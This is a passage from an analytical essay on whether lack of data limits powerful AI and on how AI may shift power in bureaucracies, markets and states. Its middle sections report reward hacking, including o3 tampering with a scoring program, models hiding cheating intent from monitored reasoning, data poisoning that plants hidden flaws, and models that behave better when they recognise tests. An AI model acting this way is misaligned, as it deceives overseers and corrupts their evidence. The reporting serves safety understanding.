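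Bad data can ruin a plan without preventing harm. In May 1999 an American bomber dropped five precisely guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. According to the US government, officials had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away but marked the wrong building on a map, and their databases still gave the embassy's old address. China has never accepted this explanation.

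Missing data protects people from an AI system only if it stops the system from acting or makes its actions harmless. Whether it does depends on which facts the task requires and how easily the system can get them.

### Errors that double

Some things are impossible to predict far ahead, however clever the forecaster is. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the exact state of the universe and could calculate its entire future. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson reply that nobody can measure anything exactly, and that in a chaotic system the uncertainty grows exponentially. Their main example is the weather, which forecasters can't predict in detail more than about ten days ahead.

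If a measurement is wrong by *e* and the error doubles every *T* days, the error after *t* days is *e* × 2^(*t*/*T*). The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some limit *L*, which happens after

*t* = *T* × log₂(*L*/*e*) days.

Suppose thermometers are accurate to 0.1°C, errors double every day, and a forecast is useless once it is wrong by 6.4°C. The forecast lasts six days, because the error reaches 6.4°C after six doublings (0.1 × 2⁶ = 6.4). Each thousandfold improvement in precision adds only about ten days, so the forecast would last about 16 days with thermometers a thousand times more precise and about 26 days with ones a million times more precise.

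Real weather may be less predictable than this, because errors in its smallest features grow fastest. Each further reduction in the starting error would then extend the forecast by less. If the first halving of the error added four days, the second two, the third one, and so on, the total gain could never exceed eight days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites an estimate that reducing today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

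### Forecasts from forty years of records

Weather forecasting also shows how badly people can overestimate the data a task requires. According to one estimate, forecasting from past records alone would require about 10³⁰ years of data. Such estimates were for a method that finds a past day almost identical to today and uses what happened next as the forecast. AI models trained on about 40 years of records now beat the best physics-based models on many standard measures.

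Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace much of this success to the coarse-graining of the records, which removes the small, fast movements of air through which errors spread to the larger patterns that forecasters care about. A model can learn the average effect of these movements without reproducing them.

Pangu-Weather, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, comes in four versions, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Forecasts from the 24-hour version stayed useful for 9.3 days. Those from the 1-hour version stayed useful for only 2.0 days, although it was trained on more detailed records. Some of the difference may come from accumulated errors, because the 1-hour version feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simplified artificial system, where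 models trained on complete data forecast about seven times worse than those trained on coarse data.

Leaving out detail has a cost. Physics-based models still do better on record-breaking weather, for which the records contain no precedent.

Even the two-week limit on forecasts may not be fixed. Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and in their most precise runs the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. But they needed the later weather to find the right starting conditions, so nobody could have made these forecasts in advance. When they matched only the first 14 days, the forecasts stayed better than ordinary ones until about day 30, roughly as one would expect from a forecast started on day 14 with very accurate data. The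 same starting conditions helped another model, Pangu-Weather, much less, so some of the adjustments were probably compensating for GraphCast's own errors.

### Steering instead of predicting

Readers of Heninger and Johnson objected that an AI system does not have to predict everything it tries to control. One pointed out that people cope with the weather mainly by preparing for whatever happens. Another suggested asking a superintelligence for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

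Suppose a drone is one metre off course, and the distance doubles every minute. After ten minutes it will be about a kilometre off. If it uses a camera to get back to within a metre of its path every minute, it will never be more than two metres off, even if it can't predict the wind any better.

This partly supports Danzig, who says that valid inferences about people depend on "constantly refreshed data". A machine that stopped receiving data about what it was steering would soon lose control of it. But control can require little data. A thermostat controls a room's temperature by measuring only that temperature, without data on causes such as an open window.

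### Proofs that need no measurements

A machine can make discoveries in mathematics without collecting any measurements. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down under these equations, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by an unreleased AI system that this can happen.

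According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from earlier ones. This checking gives an AI system reliable feedback without new facts about the world. A person still has to check that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted to prove.

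The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, had not accepted the proof when OpenAI announced it. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned little from its 166 dense pages. Human researchers had been getting close to a solution. Outside news also helped OpenAI choose the problem, since it started work after hearing a rumour that two researchers had solved a related one.

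Code provides similar feedback, because a programmer can run it and see what happens. The July agents could learn which attacks worked by trying them. An agent can write a thousand versions of a program overnight and keep the one that passes the most tests. But the tests cover only what somebody thought to check. A payroll program can run without errors and still pay people the wrong amount if nobody told the programmer about a new contract.

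### Practice in simulated worlds

Some AI systems generate their own training data. In 2017 DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go and no human games. After three days of playing against itself, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. This worked because the rules of Go fully specify the game, so the program could simulate it perfectly.

Practice of this kind can still leave gaps. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, which had also learned mainly by playing itself. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, using a strategy for surrounding stones that human amateurs could learn. KataGo had rarely met this strategy because it did not play that way itself.

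Robots face another problem, which is that a simulation never matches the world exactly. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to solve a Rubik's cube. The company randomly varied friction, cube size and other conditions so that the real hand would be one more variation. The real hand solved easier scrambles 60% of the time and the hardest ones 20% of the time.

Later results were better. Takahiro Miki and colleagues reported in 2022 that a four-legged robot trained in simulation completed an hour-long mountain hike at about the pace recommended for people. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues described a racing drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Kaufmann's team used a small amount of data from real flights to correct the simulator, as Danzig's argument would suggest. The team also warned that the drone could fail if its surroundings looked different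 from those in training.

If people know the relevant physics, simulation replaces much of the data that a robot would otherwise have to collect. Nobody has equally good rules for how a parliament or a panicking crowd will behave. A machine that practised on simulated voters would mainly learn how the simulation works, and would need data from real voters to find the simulation's errors.

### Experiments and searches

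Stuart Russell accepts these limits in *Human Compatible* (2019) but doubts that they would hold a superintelligence back for long. He agrees with the writer Kevin Kelly that the world limits how fast anyone can acquire new knowledge. To find out whether a drug cures a cancer in an animal, a scientist can inject the drug and wait several weeks, or run a simulation. But an accurate simulation requires biological knowledge that nobody has yet, so scientists have to do other experiments first.

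Russell replies that a machine could run vast numbers of experiments at once. Testing 500 drugs one after another, for three weeks each, would take almost 29 years, but a laboratory big enough to test them all together would need only three weeks. The machine could also combine the results better than people do. Russell thinks scientists may already have enough evidence to cure cancer, but that no one has put it together. A machine wouldn't need to simulate every molecule, because living things regulate themselves and simpler models can often predict how they respond.

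This argument is convincing for short experiments but less so for slow outcomes, because a drug meant to prevent deaths over ten years takes ten years to test. Researchers can look for an earlier sign that the drug works, but such signs can mislead them. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives. In a later large trial, patients taking either of two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of those taking a placebo.

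AI agents can also look for facts that somebody else already has, as the July agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Missing information can therefore motivate an agent with a goal to do harm, as well as limit what it can do.

### Persuading strangers

Danzig predicts that the road to the takeover Bostrom describes would be "paved by data about human beings". Such data may be hard to use, however. Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain makes some behaviour inherently unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. Russell argues that people can use their own minds to imagine what others feel, whereas a machine has to learn this from behaviour and research. He expected machines to take longer to understand people well than to gain most other abilities.

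Persuasion may not require much understanding. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

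The models moved people's views by about 13 points on average, compared with about 8 for the debaters and 5 for randomly chosen members of the public. In a second experiment, the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI. The researchers also made some of the models write as briefly and slowly as a debater. The table compares each group with unrestricted AI in the same experiment.

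| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The unrestricted models made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted ones about 12. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed people's views more. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from how much it could say about the issue.

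The models and participants were strangers, which suggests that a model can persuade people without a detailed file on each of them. Such a file might still help, but the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive, and another that found only a small benefit from personalisation.

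When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI raised much more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did, but only from a £1 bonus that participants could keep or give away. All the participants had agreed to take part in paid studies, and most conversations lasted several minutes. A model might do worse with people who did not want to talk to it, or whose friends disagreed with it.

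How much a persuader needs to know also depends on its goal. A political campaign can win a close election without knowing which voters changed their minds. But a blackmailer needs to know a true secret about one particular official.

People may give chatbots some of this information. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. In Danzig's terms, chatbots can now seduce people into disclosing information, as markets do. But a running model normally has access only to its own conversation and any records the developer lets it consult. The developer may have access to many more conversations, so for now its staff may be able to learn far more about users than the model can.

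### Corrupted training data

Danzig also expects false data to limit AI. False data differs from missing data because a system may act on it confidently and someone may have planted it deliberately.

In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of corrupted documents needed to plant a hidden flaw in a model stayed about the same as models and their training sets grew. They tested only a harmless flaw, in models much smaller than the leading ones. Still, a larger training set may not protect a model against a deliberate attack, even though honest mistakes tend to average out.

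A hidden flaw can make a model misbehave only in circumstances an attacker chose, while the model remains capable and useful to everyone else. Corrupted data may therefore give the attacker some of the model's power rather than reduce it.

Text written by earlier models can distort training even without an attacker. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare disease. If a model writes 1,000 new documents, each with the same chance of mentioning the disease, there is a 37% chance that none of them does (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A second model trained only on those documents would learn nothing about the disease, and neither would a third trained only on the second's output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that rare cases disappeared when they repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier ones. But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that developers could avoid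 this collapse by keeping the original human data and adding the new text to it.

### Models that exploit flawed scoring

Developers often train and test models by scoring their work automatically. If the score is easier to raise than the quality of the work, a model may learn to raise the score instead, as Goodhart's law predicts.

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

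More capable models can tamper with the scoring itself. In 2025 METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster. Instead, the model found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated and returned it. It also disabled part of the timing system, so the scoring program could not measure speed accurately.

In cases like these, the developers may have bad information even when the model's is excellent. If they reward a high score without checking how the model got it, they can train the model to cheat more often. Penalising what the model writes about cheating can make the cheating harder to detect. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model not to state in its written reasoning that it intended to cheat. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model learned to leave out the intention but often still cheated. The developers had made their own evidence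 less reliable, much as Mao did when he punished officials who reported bad news.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The inspectors' instruments correctly measured emissions during the test, but the inspectors needed to know what the cars emitted on the road.

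Language models can often recognise tests too. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Newer models may be better at this.

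Recognising a test matters if the model then behaves differently. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models, trained o3 not to take covert actions such as hiding information from its users. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that it acted covertly less often when it was aware of being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model thinks nobody is testing it.

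Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. It will misbehave in only 2% of tests, so its developers will underestimate the problem fivefold. Running more tests would only make them more confident in the wrong figure.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to deceive inspectors, but a model may recognise a test without any plan to deceive. It may simply have learned to give careful answers to the kind of question that appears in tests. The developers' data is misleading with or without such a plan.

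### How long the limit would last

Missing data now does little to limit an AI system in mathematics or in programming tasks that already have good tests. It limits practical engineering for as long as the necessary experiments take, which might be hours to test a robot's grip and years to measure a drug's effect on survival. More laboratories would help only with experiments that can run at the same time. A detailed forecast of next month's weather may remain impossible for any machine. A secret such as a person's hiding place could stay safe for decades, or someone who knows it could soon reveal it in reply to a convincing email.

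Danzig is therefore right that a superintelligence would still need data, but its power probably would not simply be proportionate to the data it could gather. A system trying to cause harm could choose a plan that did not depend on facts it lacked. It would not need to know next month's weather to break into a computer network, or one official's secret if ten others had access to the same system. It could also do harm while acting on a false belief, as the July agents did.

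The people supervising such a system have less choice about what they need to know. They have to judge how it will behave in situations they have not tested, and a more capable system may be better at recognising when it is being tested.

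## What changes when bureaucracies and markets run on AI?

The people who supervise an AI system are usually officials or managers who also use it to do their organisation's work. Danzig expected the first serious problems with AI to come from the way bureaucracies and markets use it, rather than from AI systems acting on their own. *The Third Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay written after a conversation with him, describes bureaucracies, markets and AI as an ecosystem rather than a hierarchy, and says society has to regulate them together. A bank, for example, is a bureaucracy that competes in a market, and it may use AI to decide who gets a loan. A regulator who examined only the software would miss the sales targets that led the bank to buy it.

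AI could make bureaucracies and markets harder to control by weakening two limits on them. They have always lacked most of the information held by the people around them and relied on people to do their work.

### Moving local knowledge to headquarters

Hayek thought central planning would fail because useful knowledge is scattered among people who cannot easily pass it on. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) examines what happens if AI can pass it on for them. In a talk on the work, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson explained its underlying principle, that an organisation should make decisions where the relevant knowledge is. While only local managers have that knowledge, headquarters does well to let them decide.

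In their model, AI weakens this reason for local control in two ways. It turns tacit knowledge into records that headquarters can use without the person who had it. It also lets headquarters take in and combine much more information than its staff could.

Suppose a chain of shops lets each manager choose her own stock, and her knowledge of local customers adds £20,000 a year to the shop's profit. Headquarters could save £12,000 a year per shop by buying in bulk, but it would lose the £20,000, so it leaves the choice to her. Then the chain installs software that learns from her orders and captures half the value of what she knows. Headquarters would now lose only £10,000 by choosing the stock itself, which is less than it would save. If better software also raised the saving to £18,000, headquarters would gain by choosing the stock even if the software captured only 15% of the value of her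 knowledge, because it would lose £17,000.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with this. They also discuss conditions that could still favour local control. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on their chapter, Goldfarb credits their model with drawing attention to the possibility of centralised power. It is hard to infer causes from the evidence, however, because many American industries were becoming more concentrated long before language models existed.

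Centralisation may also erode the knowledge it depends on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that people will have less reason to invest in their own skills. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of someone deciding where to put her savings, who has to learn about shares and bonds in general as well as her own income and appetite for risk. People usually learn both at once, and in doing so add to the general knowledge everyone shares. If software gives each person the answer for her own case, fewer people may do this learning. The shop manager's successor might never find out why customers in that town stopped buying umbrellas, and headquarters would be relying on what the previous manager knew.

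### Replacing officials

Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier (2025), in *AGI, governments, and free societies*, expect AI to relieve similar limits in government. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that matches or exceeds human decision-making in every field. They describe two ways a government might use it. One vast system could handle every task through a single interface and send information wherever it was needed. Or many separate AI agents could fill the offices of a bureaucracy like Weber's and apply its rules more consistently than people do. They accept that either could make government harder to understand, less faithful to society's goals and more dangerous to liberty.

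In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi say that speculation about AGI helped inspire the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut large parts of the federal bureaucracy and used language models for many open-ended tasks, often very badly. Someone close to DOGE told one of them that firing experts would not harm national security, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to abolish most of the jobs anyway. Dean Ball, later the main drafter of the administration's AI plan, wrote in 2025 that a chief executive's orders lose accuracy at every level of management, but that millions of AI agents would carry them out in unison.

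This could be a real gain in an organisation with many layers of managers, but removing layers would not make the original reports true. Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to manipulate what the AI reads. If an official's promotion depends on a model's summary of his district, he can tell his subordinates to write the documents it will summarise. Given China's harvest reports for 1958, a model could have quickly produced a clear account of grain that did not exist. Farrell and Shalizi think AI could end up helping either senior officials or their subordinates, depending on the technology and how people respond to it.

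They also argue that no optimiser can settle a conflict between goals. The Work Projects Administration, an American job-creation agency of the 1930s, had to choose between helping unemployed people immediately and stimulating the wider economy. Suppose an agency could create 100 jobs this month or 150 next year. If a job now counts for twice as much as a job next year, the immediate scheme scores higher, by 200 to 150, but if it counts for only 1.2 times as much, the later scheme does, by 150 to 120. Software can do this calculation once somebody has chosen the weight, but choosing the weight is the political decision. An official who simply asks a model which scheme is better in effect leaves that choice to the model, perhaps without anyone noticing.

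Unusual cases cause further trouble. Farrell and Shalizi cite work by Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who point out that an official can use a strange case to rethink what a rule means. An algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, sometimes with great confidence. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to select childcare benefit claims for checking. The model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk and gave reviewing staff no explanation of its scores. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for money, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Harsh laws and officials' own decisions also caused much of the harm, so removing the model would not have prevented all of it.

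Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to help organisations use what their own staff know. A model could connect papers in a Nebraska field office with statistics from Florida and national figures held near Washington. It could also translate between the jargons of the American armed services, whose different terms may cause serious coordination failures. But sometimes two services use different words because they do different things, and a smooth translation can hide the difference until an operation goes wrong. Sceptics also fear that people will lose freedoms that depend on the state being unable to piece together everything it knows.

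The two writers make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using AI will be harder to steer than either enthusiasts or critics expect. That is plausible but offers limited comfort, because a government could gain a great deal of power over its citizens even if its leaders had only partial control of their own officials.

### Censors who run out of examples

A government that punishes criticism also deprives its AI of examples of that criticism. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. People who expect punishment keep their opinions to themselves, so more effective repression leaves fewer critical posts for training a model to find the opinions a censor is looking for.

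*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes how Yang tested this on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, using a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company to score them. Yang found that automated censorship became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises, when a government most needs it to be accurate. Adding more posts from the same censored network hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, whose users could write more freely, improved accuracy significantly.

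Free speech abroad helped to train domestic censors. Farrell's article reminded one reader of an old joke in which communism conquers the world, but the Soviets keep Finland capitalist to find out what things should cost.

Foreign posts are an imperfect substitute, because Chinese speakers abroad do not discuss politics quite as people in China would if they could. Users also keep inventing puns, euphemisms and words that sound like banned ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). But many language models already learn from text written all over the world. A censor who starts with one of these may have much of the information that Weibo lacked, so the problem is probably less severe than it would be with a model trained on Weibo alone.

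### Ten thousand false alarms

Finding a hidden opponent is harder than finding a forbidden post. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that a government has to decide how suspicious someone must look before an AI system flags them. If the threshold is high, the system misses real opponents, but lowering it means flagging many innocent people.

Consider a city of a million people in which one person in 10,000 is planning to resist the government. A system that correctly classifies 99% of opponents and 99% of everyone else will flag 99 of the 100 opponents, but also about 10,000 innocent people. If the police raise the threshold so that the system wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand but catches only 60% of opponents, it will flag 60 opponents and about 1,000 innocent people.

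| Threshold | Opponents flagged | Opponents missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | About 10,000 |
| High | 60 | 40 | About 1,000 |

At the low threshold, only about one flagged person in a hundred is an opponent. A more accurate system would raise fewer false alarms, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. A second check that was just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes would cut the number of innocent people flagged from 10,000 to about 100 and still catch 98 opponents. In practice, though, two checks often rely on the same data and make the same mistakes.

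Their better argument is that people change their behaviour and officials distort the data. During the Covid pandemic, Chinese authorities gave residents a green, yellow or red health code that determined where they could go. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a cycle they call "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens its controls until people rebel and then loosens them abruptly. In November 2022, protesters in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words. In December, the government lifted most Covid restrictions, while the authorities detained or pressured some protesters.

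A government may also be willing to punish everyone the system flags, in which case it does not need to know which of them, if any, are opponents. According to internal documents published in 2019 by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, a police data system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps.

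*AI-tocracy*, a study in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, finds that unrest in parts of China led local governments to buy more facial-recognition AI, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This fits Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that AI is good at confirming someone's identity when the state already has a photograph and a reason to look, but much worse at picking out future rebels from a whole population. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* notes that Chinese people still protest about unpaid wages and land seizures.

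Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but many kept breaking it, and in January 2026 huge crowds joined an uprising. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived by having armed men shoot protesters, killing perhaps more than 30,000. In an October 2026 article for the Journal of Democracy, Lian argues that rulers who use AI for surveillance still depend on enforcers, who may shirk, defect or disobey. Truex's *will ai create permanent dictatorships* quotes a warning that future rulers might replace the enforcers too.

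### An economy that needs fewer workers

*Gradual disempowerment* is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over society step by step as AI replaces their work, without any AI system seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well largely because they need people.

Their account of the economy begins with wages. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up nearly 70% of the economy. Someone can buy a cup of coffee even if the farmers, drivers and baristas who supply it don't care about her, because they want to earn a living and she earns money from useful work of her own.

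If AI does some of this work more cheaply, a firm that keeps its human staff has higher costs than its rivals and may lose business to them, like a Staffordshire potter who refused to employ children. Employers can also copy AI in minutes and do not have to pay it a minimum wage or social security contributions. People who expect AI to take over a profession stop training for it, which makes employers even more reliant on AI.

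As wages shrink, workers have less to spend, and firms earn more by selling to the owners of AI or to other automated businesses. Suppose workers earn 60 of an economy's 100 units of income. AI then triples total income to 300, but the workers' share falls to a tenth, so they earn 30. If the government gives them another 60, they have 90 and are better off than before, but two-thirds of their income depends on the government's willingness to keep paying.

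Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of situation *relative* disempowerment, because people may live well while having less say in what the economy produces. In the *absolute* version, automated firms outbid people for land and energy until some cannot afford necessities. Rising wages would not rule this out. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages grow while AI still needs human help, then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

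Many economists would object that earlier machines also destroyed jobs, and that people moved into new ones. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a calculator could do arithmetic but could not decide when to use it, whereas AI may be able to do both the old jobs and the new ones. Their reply depends on that forecast. If people remain better at even a modest range of valuable tasks, employers will compete to hire them and wages may hold up.

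People could also live on income from shares instead of wages. But many people own few or no shares, and ownership does not guarantee influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which was powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

### A state that needs fewer citizens

States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI companies produced most of a country's income, they would also pay most of its taxes, and the government would have less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with governments funded by oil revenue, although the evidence that oil makes countries less democratic is mixed.

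Soldiers can limit what leaders do by refusing orders. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power and planned to storm the Russian parliament building. Commanders of elite units refused to carry out the assault, and the coup collapsed within three days. With autonomous weapons that reliably obeyed their operators, the officials would have depended much less on those commanders. AI could also help a government detect a protest before it grew, but unrest is hard to predict, so it would probably often fail.

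Governments have reasons to make these changes even if nobody wants to oppress anyone. AI could process cases faster and more cheaply than officials, and a country that refused to use it might fall behind its rivals. An AI system also would not take bribes or build its own following, provided that its owners controlled it. That would appeal to any ruler who shared Frederick the Great's frustration with his officials. But a politician who relied on AI to draft a law and explain it would still be an amateur facing an expert. Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections could continue while voters, and even politicians, had little influence over what the state did.

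History gives some reason to doubt that governments look after only the people they need. Parliament limited child labour in the potteries in 1864, when neither the children nor most working men could vote. Modern governments spend heavily on pensioners, who no longer work or fight, although pensioners do vote and the taxpayers who support them expect to grow old. Kulveit and colleagues need to show that legal rights would weaken once their holders were no longer useful. The cases they cite make this plausible but do not establish it.

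### Could one system protect people from another?

Kulveit and colleagues give three replies to the objection that a government could tax AI companies and share out the money, and that voters could punish it if it did not. First, institutions can influence each other in ways that harm people as well as help them. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. Second, using one institution to correct another can shift the problem. If people live on government payments instead of wages, the government gains power over them just as they lose the influence that came with paying taxes. Third, the same incentives affect every institution at once, because companies, armies and individuals all find AI useful.

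These replies show how checks could fail, but not that they must. Parliament restrained the potteries, and it restrained the East India Company when the Company needed a loan. But Parliament did not share the problem in either case. A parliament that already relied on AI companies for revenue and advice would be in a weaker position to restrain them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that making AI systems do what their users want would not be enough to solve the problem. Suppose ten firms each pay £10 million in wages, and the workers spend all of it at the ten firms in equal amounts. An owner asks a perfectly obedient AI system whether she should replace her staff with AI. Ignoring the cost of the AI, she would save £10 million in wages and lose only £1 million in sales, because the other nine firms would bear the rest of the loss. The system truthfully tells her that she would gain £9 million.

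If all ten owners follow the same advice, each saves £10 million but loses £10 million in sales. The owners gain nothing and the workers lose their whole income, even though no AI system has disobeyed or deceived anyone. In a real economy, other customers would replace some of the lost sales, but firms would then produce what those customers wanted.

A well-designed system might also warn the owners where this was heading and help them draft an agreement or a law, much as the potters petitioned Parliament. In that case, alignment would help more than Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. But owners who expected to do better than the others could tell their systems to oppose the law. The result would depend on whose systems were most capable, as well as on whether they were obedient.

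### How much work has AI taken over?

Economic statistics usually divide income between labour and capital, so they do not show how much of that income AI produces. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Without such measures, the evidence is mainly individual cases and counts of uses.

*The Third Artificial Intelligence* reports that machines now initiate three-quarters of American stock trading. Many trading programs follow fixed rules rather than learning from data, so this figure partly reflects older software. In 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later, its chief executive said that cost-cutting had gone too far and lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again.

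The US Government Accountability Office found that 11 federal agencies reported 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 the year before. A count like this gives equal weight to a tool for drafting emails and one that helps decide who receives a benefit. Farrell and Shalizi mention a more ambitious plan from a senior Pentagon official, who wants employees to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy.

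Labour's share of American income has stayed near 60% for more than a century. This suggests that earlier technologies did not make workers unnecessary, but it is weak evidence about AI because firms are still working out how to use it. Agencies and firms could also hand many tasks to AI while people keep the important decisions, or keep most of their staff while those staff approve whatever a model recommends. The second arrangement would barely change employment figures, but people would lose much of their influence.

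### Will markets discipline the state?

*The Third Artificial Intelligence* begins with Danzig asking at a dinner whether markets would continue to discipline the state, or whether the state would discipline markets. Markets disciplined the British government in September 2022, after it announced large tax cuts under Liz Truss without explaining how it would pay for them. Investors sold British government bonds, borrowing costs jumped, and within a month Truss had dropped most of the cuts and announced her resignation. The essay contrasts Western countries with China, where Xi Jinping has brought technology founders and property companies partly under the party's control. In 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares days before what would have been the largest stock market listing in history. Its founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised the regulators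 in public.

According to the essay, companies and investors will adopt AI faster than governments, which would strengthen markets. It quotes the economist Bill Janeway, who thinks the American state has already lost much of its authority and ability to act. He says people who dominate markets try to extend their power into politics, while people who lose in either one turn to the other for help. In his view, the United States could restrain AI only after a long effort to rebuild its government.

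AI might also become a third force that serves neither investors nor governments, if agents come to do much of the trading and negotiating among themselves. The essay compares this with the medieval Church, which could excommunicate a king and so dissolve the oaths of loyalty that held his kingdom together. The Church's power rested on people's beliefs about what made a ruler legitimate, and the essay suggests that AI could gain similar authority. In one experiment, a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine helped groups discuss political questions. Its statements won wider agreement than those of human mediators and left the groups less divided. But the essay warns that hopes for wise, calming AI resemble the eighteenth-century hope that commerce would tame rulers, which came only partly true.

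It answers that AI, markets and states have no wants of their own, and that the outcome depends on who designs them and for what purpose. This leaves out dependence, which explains much of the discipline in its own examples. Investors could bring down Truss because her government had to borrow from them. A government that got its revenue by taxing a few AI companies would have less to fear from bondholders, and perhaps from voters. The companies could threaten to leave, as Montesquieu's merchants did, although data centres are harder to move than wealth held in bills of exchange.

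## Which ways of controlling institutions would work on AI?

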